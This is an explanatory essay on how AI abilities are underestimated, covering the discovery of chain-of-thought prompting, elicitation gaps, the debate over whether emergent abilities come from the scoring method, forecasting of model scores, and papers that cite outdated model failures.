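Researchers understand part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, small components that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. Suppose a prompt mentions "Mrs. Abernathy" and later reaches "Mrs." again. One component has already marked "Abernathy" as the word that came after "Mrs." A second, the induction head, finds the word with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

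Their 2022 study found that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of that ability, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational. Exact copying can't solve the puzzle about "dengar", because "garden" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match looser patterns, such as a phrase and its translation, but this is still far from fully explaining how GPT-3 unscrambles a word.

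Much of the recent work uses small networks and simple mathematics so that researchers can control exactly what the networks are trained on. Suppose a hidden rule turns two numbers, a and b, into 3a − 2b. The prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2, and the network has to work out that (2, 1) gives 4. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained networks on linear rules like this one. When the training rules were too alike, the networks worked only on similar rules. With more varied training, they switched to a general solution that worked for linear rules unlike any they had been trained on.

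This suggests that retrieval and learning are both possible, and that the variety of the training data helps determine which one a network develops. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise distinguishes between using the context to pick the right task and performing well on tasks absent from training. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more strongly for learning. It discusses agents that learn by trial and error and keep improving at unfamiliar tasks while their parameters stay frozen, which memorized tasks could not explain. However, these agents are not language models, and learning linear rules is much simpler than learning from the web.

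Even the general solutions have limits. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that in-context learning can't work if a new task is completely unrelated to those in training. Brown and colleagues thought from the start that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but that it probably learned to unscramble words, or to use made-up ones, from the prompt. Told that "to screeg" something means to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about two people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes".

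## Chain-of-thought: an ability that depended on how the model was asked

When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, the examples in their prompts showed questions and answers but not the steps in between. GPT-3 got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Within two months, hobbyists found that GPT-3 could often solve problems it otherwise got wrong if they guided it one step at a time. Most researchers learned of this only in 2022, from papers on what is now called *chain-of-thought prompting*.

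### Why written steps help

A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, and every pass goes through the same number of layers (96 in GPT-3). If the first token has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into one pass, as Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. When the model writes out a step first, it reads that step on every later pass and can use the result without working it out again.

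*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that shows the difference. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. When the researchers asked Google's PaLM for the total straight away, it answered 1000. To get even the first digit right, it had to do three multiplications and add the results before writing anything.

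The researchers then put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, and PaLM worked through the bill:

1. The donuts cost 3 × 68 = 204.
2. The cupcakes cost 2 × 80 = 160.
3. The cheesecakes cost 6 × 55 = 330.
4. The total is 204 + 160 + 330 = 694, which is correct.

Writing "204" took only one multiplication. By the last line all three costs were in the text, and PaLM only had to add them.

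Each step still has to be right. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern Branwen simplifies by assuming that every step succeeds with probability p, so a solution with n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step would then solve 59% of five-step problems, and one that is right 99% of the time would solve 95%. This helps explain why small models, which make more mistakes per step, gain so little from writing steps out.

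Extra passes alone don't explain the benefit. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, whose 2022 paper gave the technique its name, also had models write a row of dots in place of the working. The dots gave a model more passes but no intermediate results, and it did about as well as it did with no steps. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either.

Branwen suspects that GPT-3 rarely wrote out steps unprompted because people rarely write them out in the text it learned from. A question on a web page is usually followed by an answer, so GPT-3 produced an answer, even when it could not calculate the right one before responding.

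### From a fantasy game to the research literature

In the text adventure *AI Dungeon*, the player types what a character says or does, and a language model writes what happens next. By the summer of 2020, subscribers could play it with GPT-3, and some players on the forum 4chan gave the game's characters mathematics problems. GPT-3 usually failed when players simply asked for the answer, but they could get it to solve a problem by having a character explain each step. Branwen's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists screenshots of these sessions.

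| Date | What happened | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 0 |
| July 2020 | Players post step-by-step solutions on 4chan, and the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posts others on July 17 | 2 |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell describe the method in a paper | 9 |
| October 2021 | Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI train GPT-3 to write out solutions to school word problems | 17 |
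| November 2021 | Maxwell Nye and colleagues train models to use "scratchpads" | 18 |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues get worked solutions by prompting alone | 20 |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues get them with one added sentence | 24 |

A *scratchpad* is space where a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Nye's group trained a model on problems with these steps written out, and its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 32% to 51%. Both Nye's group and Cobbe's changed the model's parameters, so a reader could suppose that the training had created the ability.

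Wei's group wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and put them in the prompt before the question, without changing the model's parameters. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that Cobbe's group had released, PaLM scored 17.9% with examples that gave only the answers and 56.9% with worked ones.

If GPT-3 had the ability at all, it had it by May 2020, and players demonstrated it that July. January 2022 is a reasonable date for acceptance, because other research groups started building on Wei's paper within weeks. That makes the recognition lag 20 months, though Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19. If only Kojima's paper convinced the field, the lag was 24 months. On either count, finding a prompt that worked took about two months, and most of the delay came afterwards.

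### What one sentence changed

Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice for each problem, without giving it any examples. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt was the question and that reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and they recorded the number the model produced.

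Most of their results come from text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The added sentence raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several operations. It also raised the model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, above the 33% that OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 had scored.

The wording mattered, but it did not have to be exact. On MultiArith, the model scored 77.3% with "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think". It scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", about the same as with nothing added. So the gain came from getting the model to write out steps, not just from adding a sentence.

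These scores come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on newer data, so they can't show what GPT-3 could do in 2020. But Kojima's group also ran MultiArith on the model that OpenAI's service still offered as the original GPT-3.

| Model | Question only | Eight examples, answers only | Added sentence | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
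| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 14.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 33.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

The 2020 model therefore had some of the ability. It solved more than five times as many problems when given worked examples as when given examples with only the answers, and the worked examples did not contain the solutions to the test problems. But it still got more than half of the problems wrong, too many for anyone to rely on it for school arithmetic. Matuschak concludes that a publicly released model turned out to be "much more capable than we'd thought". That is right, but people had missed less in 2020 than the famous jump to 78.7% suggests, because much of that jump depended on later training.

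The sentence barely helped smaller models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, responded to one problem with a list of more than 20 numbered steps, all of them empty.

The trick also failed on some tasks that look ideal for it. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (June 2022), Akyürek and Akyürek tested a version of GPT-3 on sums of up to seven digits. When the numbers were written the usual way, worked examples did no better than plain ones, perhaps because the model had already learned its own way of adding. When the researchers put commas between the digits, plain examples failed and worked ones helped a great deal, especially if they spelled out every carried digit. Telling the model to think step by step, without examples, did not work.

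### Why players found it first

Researchers comparing several models usually grade short answers automatically and give every model the same prompt, since changing it partway through would spoil the comparison. In the standard "Q:" and "A:" layout, the answer comes immediately after the question, which works poorly for problems with several steps.

Players did not have to keep a comparison fair, so when a character got a sum wrong, they could question it, explain the problem again or start over as often as they liked. They were also already writing dialogue, where a character might naturally give a patient explanation. The game had passed a million players by February 2020, when it still ran on GPT-2, although only those who chose the premium version later got GPT-3.

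The same freedom made their reports hard to use. A screenshot of a correct solution doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how much of the thinking the player did. For example, in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list by splitting the job in two. One session returned the first number in the list and another kept the running total. His demonstration was careful and linked to the full sessions, but he had corrected GPT-3 along the way, and it still made mistakes with larger sums. He said he had almost given up several times.

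One reader warned that people would be most impressed when the human's share of the work was hardest to see. Another gave GPT-3 a similar question and got a useless reply. Robertson answered that this reader had probably stopped too soon. He may have been right, but it is difficult for others to check a method that works only with patience.

Even reaching GPT-3 took some knowledge. It was an option called "Dragon", which was off by default. A commenter in *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, warned that the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply even with Dragon switched on. A researcher who asked only one question would therefore have been testing GPT-2.

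Reynolds and McDonell noted in 2021 that people mostly shared such methods on blogs and social media. They wrote that they were formalizing what these users had found, and suggested a sentence that prompts a model to split a problem into steps, but they did not measure how well it worked. When Kojima's group tested the same sentence on text-davinci-002 a year later, the model scored 72.2% on MultiArith. Publishing scores in 2021 would probably have persuaded more researchers than another good example.

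### Who deserves the credit

In April 2026 the journalist Alex Reisner argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies' "reasoning" is a copy of a trick that gamers invented on 4chan. The gamers do seem to have been the first to show the trick publicly with GPT-3, and the early academic papers that made it famous did not make their role widely known.

Copying is harder to establish. One line of influence is documented, in that Reynolds and McDonell credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid, and Kojima's group cited Reynolds and McDonell. Other groups may well have had the idea independently, since schoolchildren are commonly told to show their work. The idea was also older than GPT-3. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network to write out its reasoning for algebra problems before choosing an answer.

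The players discovered that a general-purpose model would do this without being trained for it. Wei's and Kojima's groups measured how often it worked, with which models and on which tasks. They fixed their prompts in advance, so nobody could help the model as it worked. Both contributions were needed before anyone could rely on the result.

### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the best known score of a model on a test minus its default score, meaning its score when someone simply asks the question. It measures how far an evaluator who doesn't look for a better method will underclaim. Kojima and colleagues' figures, some of which come from related papers, give these gaps:

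| Model and test | Default | Best | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, MultiArith | 3.3% | 44.3% | 41.0 |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 17.7% | 93.0% | 75.3 |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 12.5% | 74.4% | 61.9 |
| PaLM, multiple-choice algebra | 23.4% | 48.3% | 24.9 |
| PaLM, simpler word problems | 63.1% | 86.6% | 23.5 |

PaLM's gap on GSM8K had several sources. The model scored 43.0% with the added sentence and 56.9% with worked examples. Its score reached 74.4% when researchers had it solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, which required about 40 times as much computation.

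All of these are minimum estimates, because someone may find a better method later. But a badly chosen default prompt can inflate the gap. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence seemed to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. The lower score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was not answering in the expected form. When Kojima's group ended the default prompt with "The answer is", its score rose to 54.3%, and nearly all of the advantage disappeared. The same change raised the default score on MultiArith only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so most of the gap there was real.

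Gaps also appeared outside arithmetic. Reynolds and McDonell tested a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on translating French. A prompt in OpenAI's style scored 18.7 without examples, while one that only named the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. Branwen's directory also lists a 2020 experiment with a reported score of 69% on practice questions from a word-meaning test. GPT-3's official score on that test was 49%.

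Written steps help mostly with mathematics and logic. Zayne Sprague and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 after reviewing more than 100 papers and running their own tests on 14 models. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, steps made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Kojima's group had also found no benefit on commonsense questions, where text-davinci-002 sometimes reached a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

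In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement as from prompting, tools and other methods applied after training. For most of the methods they studied, the answer was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. These estimates are rough, but they imply that such methods could improve an existing model as much as training a new generation would.

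### Making the trick part of training

Developers soon began training models to reason step by step without being asked. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Usually, the developer gives the model problems with answers that software can check, lets it write many attempts, and rewards the ones that reach the correct answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to try different approaches and check its own work.

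OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training DeepSeek-R1. One version, R1-Zero, was given no human examples of reasoning in this stage of training and was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. Its score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

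It isn't clear how much of this was new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without the extra training could match or beat their reasoning versions when given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, and counted as solving a problem if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. But a correct answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is, so for that user, a model that is right the first time is a jump in capability.

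People also disagree about whether the written steps count as reasoning, a dispute that Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* made famous. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the method improves results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Kojima's group had already seen signs of this when it found that 22% of a sample of 50 correct answers to commonsense questions came with faulty reasoning. That is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as an explanation, even though the answers were still correct.

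The extra computation may not always appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets the model work outside the step-by-step sequence most reasoning models follow.

Training on chains of thought raised some scores too quickly for forecasters to keep up. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and reported that the best models solved under 2% of them. About six weeks later, on December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 had solved 25%, so anyone who had just answered a survey about AI progress in 2025 had started from an outdated score. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, it solved only about 10%. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested,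 and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI had probably also allowed more computing time per problem, so part of the difference may have been an elicitation gap.

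## Whether sudden jumps come from the models or from the scoring

GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers, while smaller versions mostly could not, even though the models' average error in predicting text had fallen smoothly as they grew. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps happen inside the models or come from the way people score them. If they come from the scoring, a better test could have shown the ability developing before the jump.

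### Abilities that only large models had

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They borrowed the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large collections of simple parts can behave in ways nobody would guess from the parts.

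Their graphs plot a model's score against the computation used to train it, and each mark along the bottom stands for ten times as much as the last. For an emergent ability, the line runs flat at the level of guessing, sometimes across several tenfold increases, and then turns sharply upward. These are some of their examples, with the size at which each ability appeared:

| Task | Model | Parameters |
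|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Learning terms such as compass directions on a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size, scored above chance on MMLU with 70 billion parameters. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model had not, although those two models were each more than twice its size.

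Two of the researchers also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many research groups. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. On another 45, no model did better than guessing, and the remaining 40 fit none of these groups. Sudden improvement was common, but most tasks did not show it, and it followed no obvious pattern. The first famous examples came from arithmetic, yet a fairly low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

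Wei and colleagues called the tasks that no model could do prime candidates for future emergence. That October, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported that existing models could do some of these tasks, such as arithmetic with several operations, if the models wrote out their steps first, so those tasks did not need a larger model.

### How strict scoring makes a slope look like a cliff

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. It rests on the same arithmetic as Branwen's account of written steps: a model that gets each of L independent steps right with probability p solves the whole problem with probability p^L. An *exact-match* score gives credit only for a completely correct answer, so it measures p^L rather than p. For problems with ten steps, the results are:

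| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of steps right | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

An improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the exact-match score, but an equal improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies it by more than ten and looks like a breakthrough on a graph.

Small tests make jumps look more sudden than they are, because a model that solves one problem in 1,000 will usually score zero on a test of 100. Wide gaps between model sizes, like the one between GPT-3 and the next-largest model in its family, have the same effect.

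The steps in a real problem aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get two digits wrong instead of one. The formula is a rough approximation, but people can check its predictions.

### Removing jumps and creating them

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, the models' results on long answers rose sharply with model size. The researchers then graded the same answers by *edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or changed to correct an answer. If the right answer is 8,189 and a model writes 8,179, it gets no credit under exact match, even though only one digit is wrong. By edit distance, the models improved smoothly with size.

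They also kept exact match but wrote many more test problems. Even the smallest model got some right, more often than chance would explain. The smaller models had been getting better at arithmetic all along. Edit distance may overstate how much they improved, though, because a model can learn how many digits to write, and what the first one should be, long before it learns to carry.

Next, they looked at where people had reported emergence in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the cases used one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are also two of the most common measures in BIG-Bench. The researchers got better evidence by switching measures on several multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's grades had jumped. The jump disappeared when they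 used the *Brier score*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Some networks compressed small photographs and then reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability. Other networks identified handwritten characters, and their smooth improvement became a jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

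These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced every jump in language models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's limitations section. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

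### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that exact match might make gradual gains look like emergence, and they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models had been giving the right answer a higher probability while their scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps under measures that give partial credit, including BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU scores can change abruptly too. BLEU can give zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference, however many single words match.

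Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to attribute to scoring, since each question needs only one answer. On three such tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave more probability to both the right and wrong options, until at some size the two probabilities diverged. A later paper by Schaeffer's group, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), says such scores are hard to forecast because of the probability on wrong options. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right option from 1% to 10%, but its probability for a wrong one rises from 2% to 12%. The model still picks the wrong option, even though its error on the right answer has fallen a great deal.

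Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most thorough reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. They compared the models by loss, the average error in predicting text, rather than by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained on more text or large and trained on less.

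On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, roughly the loss of a model that gives the correct next token a probability of 11% every time. These four were two exams, MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. For the exams, the researchers also used a smooth measure, the probability of the correct option, and it stayed flat until the same point. They did not do this for the word problems, so strict scoring could still explain the flat start there.

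Du and colleagues also explain how a Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns 25% to every option gets 0.75. Neither model uses the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the LaMDA comparison, and that only the largest model had beaten guessing.

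Even so, the scores that Du and colleagues call emergent rose gradually once they started to improve. The late start remained after the change of measure, and it is fair to call that emergence only if the word doesn't imply a sudden jump.

Some abrupt changes during training may come from the model rather than the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several smooth measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, and found abrupt changes in them at the same point in training. As with induction heads, which form early in training, the evidence is clearest in small models, so it is little help in predicting whether a large model will suddenly learn to plan a cyberattack.

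The jumps may also have a third explanation, besides scoring and new skills. Most of these tests put worked examples in the prompt, and larger models make better use of them. Developers also often train models to follow instructions. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers think these two improvements account for the supposedly emergent abilities. If so, a model that has just become able to use the examples would appear to acquire many separate skills at once.

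### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

People usually need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a program that gets one digit of an account number wrong, and software with one broken function out of ten may not run. If usefulness depends on every step, raising accuracy per step from 0.7 to 0.9 turns a useless system into one that is sometimes useful, and raising it to 0.99 makes the system one that people might pay for. The jump in the score is then a jump in capability, even though nothing inside the model changed suddenly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about safety policy, where the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing.

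A smooth curve is not necessarily predictable. Wei and colleagues had smooth error curves for their six tasks but could not work out from them where the scores would rise. One reason is that long problems magnify small mistakes in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 95% of steps right, and it gets 97%. On problems with 50 steps, the forecaster would predict a score of 8%, but the model would score 22%.

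Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the large models existed. To show that someone could have predicted the jump, a researcher has to choose the measure and write down the forecast before the models exist.

### Forecasting a score before the model exists

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its computation. It also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its computation. OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training began.

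The method relies on a regularity in the logarithm of the *pass rate*, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. On average, minus the logarithm of the pass rate is about

αC^(−k),

where C is training computation and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and four others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

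OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs the small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't handle problems they never solve, where a jump would be most surprising. The report also says that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible from the odds, regardless of whether it won. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

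Small models may solve a problem so rarely that nobody notices. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues therefore let a model try each problem until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If the first success came on attempt 20,000, they estimated a success rate of 1 in 20,000. They trained two series of models on different mixtures of text, measured those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used the results to forecast the scores of models with 2.4 billion. They fitted curves both to each test as a whole and to each problem separately.

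| Test | Actual score | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast missed the actual score by 0.05%, and the worst by 21%. These are good results for abilities that an ordinary test would barely detect. However, the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make the forecasts, and the method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where random guesses are right a quarter of the time.

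Hu and colleagues also found tasks that didn't fit their formula. On five of eight small tests of unusual patterns in the prompt, success grew faster and faster relative to the formula's curve. The other three were too hard for the smallest models even with 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the chances of success on several steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because progress on the whole problem would slow as the hardest step became the limit. They suggest that larger models switch to a better internal method, but they tested this only by showing that such a switch could fit the curves.

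Snell and colleagues instead looked for early signs by fine-tuning models that did no better than guessing on a test, using examples of the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting did, and more examples made it appear in weaker ones still. By repeating this with fewer and fewer examples, they could estimate how good a model would have to be to do the task from a prompt alone.

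They tried this on models with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models trained using about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. On a common-sense test and a grammar test, it worked only with models trained using at least about half of that computation. Some forecasts from weaker models were far off, and on GSM8K one failure fell between two successes.

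A forecast counted as a success if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. That margin would be generous for large models, because a small drop in loss can take many more parameters. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve hard programming problems. They estimated that this would require a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. They could not check the forecast because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

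Some earlier forecasts may have failed because nobody had tuned the small models properly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as how fast the parameters change. The researchers could not see a scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, starting from models with just 4 million parameters.

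That helps with forecasting loss, but predicting a particular ability from loss is still difficult. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and they warn that small errors build up when a curve is extended. Du and colleagues could find their threshold of 2.2 only by training models on both sides of it, and it doesn't apply to models trained on different text, because their losses aren't comparable. Apparent successes also need care, since *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training models on the test task can make their scores look more predictable.

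### What a score of zero can hide

An exact-match score is a sensible way to judge whether people can rely on a system, but a poor way to judge how close a failing system is to succeeding. Smoother measures help with that, though the Brier example shows that they can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when researchers change the measure, the prompt or the part of the test they examine, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. Researchers should make the same checks when a score stays flat.

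Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time. It will solve about one problem in 165, so on a test of 100 problems it will score zero more often than not. A model that can't do any of the steps will also score zero. If the next version of the first model gets 90% of the steps right, it will solve about a third of the problems, and researchers who recorded only the zero will think the ability appeared suddenly.

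## How papers, incentives and rival schools distort judgments

Most people with an opinion about what AI can do have never tested it themselves. They rely on papers, which often describe older systems, and on announcements by people with something to gain. Overclaims and underclaims can therefore last for years after someone publishes evidence against them.

### Old failures cited against new systems

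Bowman collected examples of papers that understate what current language systems can do. One concerns SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang fooled the best programs by adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage. In a passage about Super Bowls, the correct answer to a question about a 38-year-old quarterback was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in the "Champ Bowl", a program answered "Jeff Dean".

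They used two versions of the attack. In the weaker one, they added a sentence picked at random from a set of candidates. In the stronger one, they tried several and kept whichever lowered the score most. The scores below give partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

| Program | Year | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
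| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

BERT and XLNet are language models that learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on SQuAD. Researchers adopted this method after Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, and within two years it had cut the error rate under attack by about half. Papers went on citing Jia and Liang as if nothing had changed. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen used their result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Linzen had a point, since the stronger attack still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points. But it had lowered ReasoNet's by 42, and readers couldn't learn of this improvement from the citation.

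New experiments also often used outdated models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed pretrained language models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language technology. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year.

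Careful analysis takes time, and an older model lets researchers check their results against earlier work. But many of these teams could have added a newer model with little extra work, because BERT's successors ran on almost the same code. The choice of model made a large difference on the Winograd schemas, a test in which systems must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. On one version of this test, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa, a 2020 model, scored 96%.

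Other underclaims come from tests that researchers built from a model's mistakes. People write questions while a model answers them, and only the questions it gets wrong go into the test. If a model answers 98% of 50,000 questions correctly, it will score zero on a test made of the 1,000 it missed. A careful person could also score zero on a test made of questions they had been marked wrong on, because people disagree about the right answer to many language questions. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but the score is almost no evidence of how often the model fails. Bowman found papers that used such scores to argue, for example, that language models ignore the word "not".

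He also found that later authors had cited an argument about a definition as if it were an experimental result. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Under that definition, even a flawless translation program trained only on text would have no access to meaning, so the argument doesn't predict that a system will make any particular mistake. Later papers cited it as though it had revealed a fault in particular models, and one even offered a new training technique as a remedy, although the technique still used only text.

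Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to make it fail. He doesn't ask the same of reports of success, because developers usually make sure a new model keeps the old one's abilities, while they try to fix the old one's failures.

### Why researchers understate their competitors

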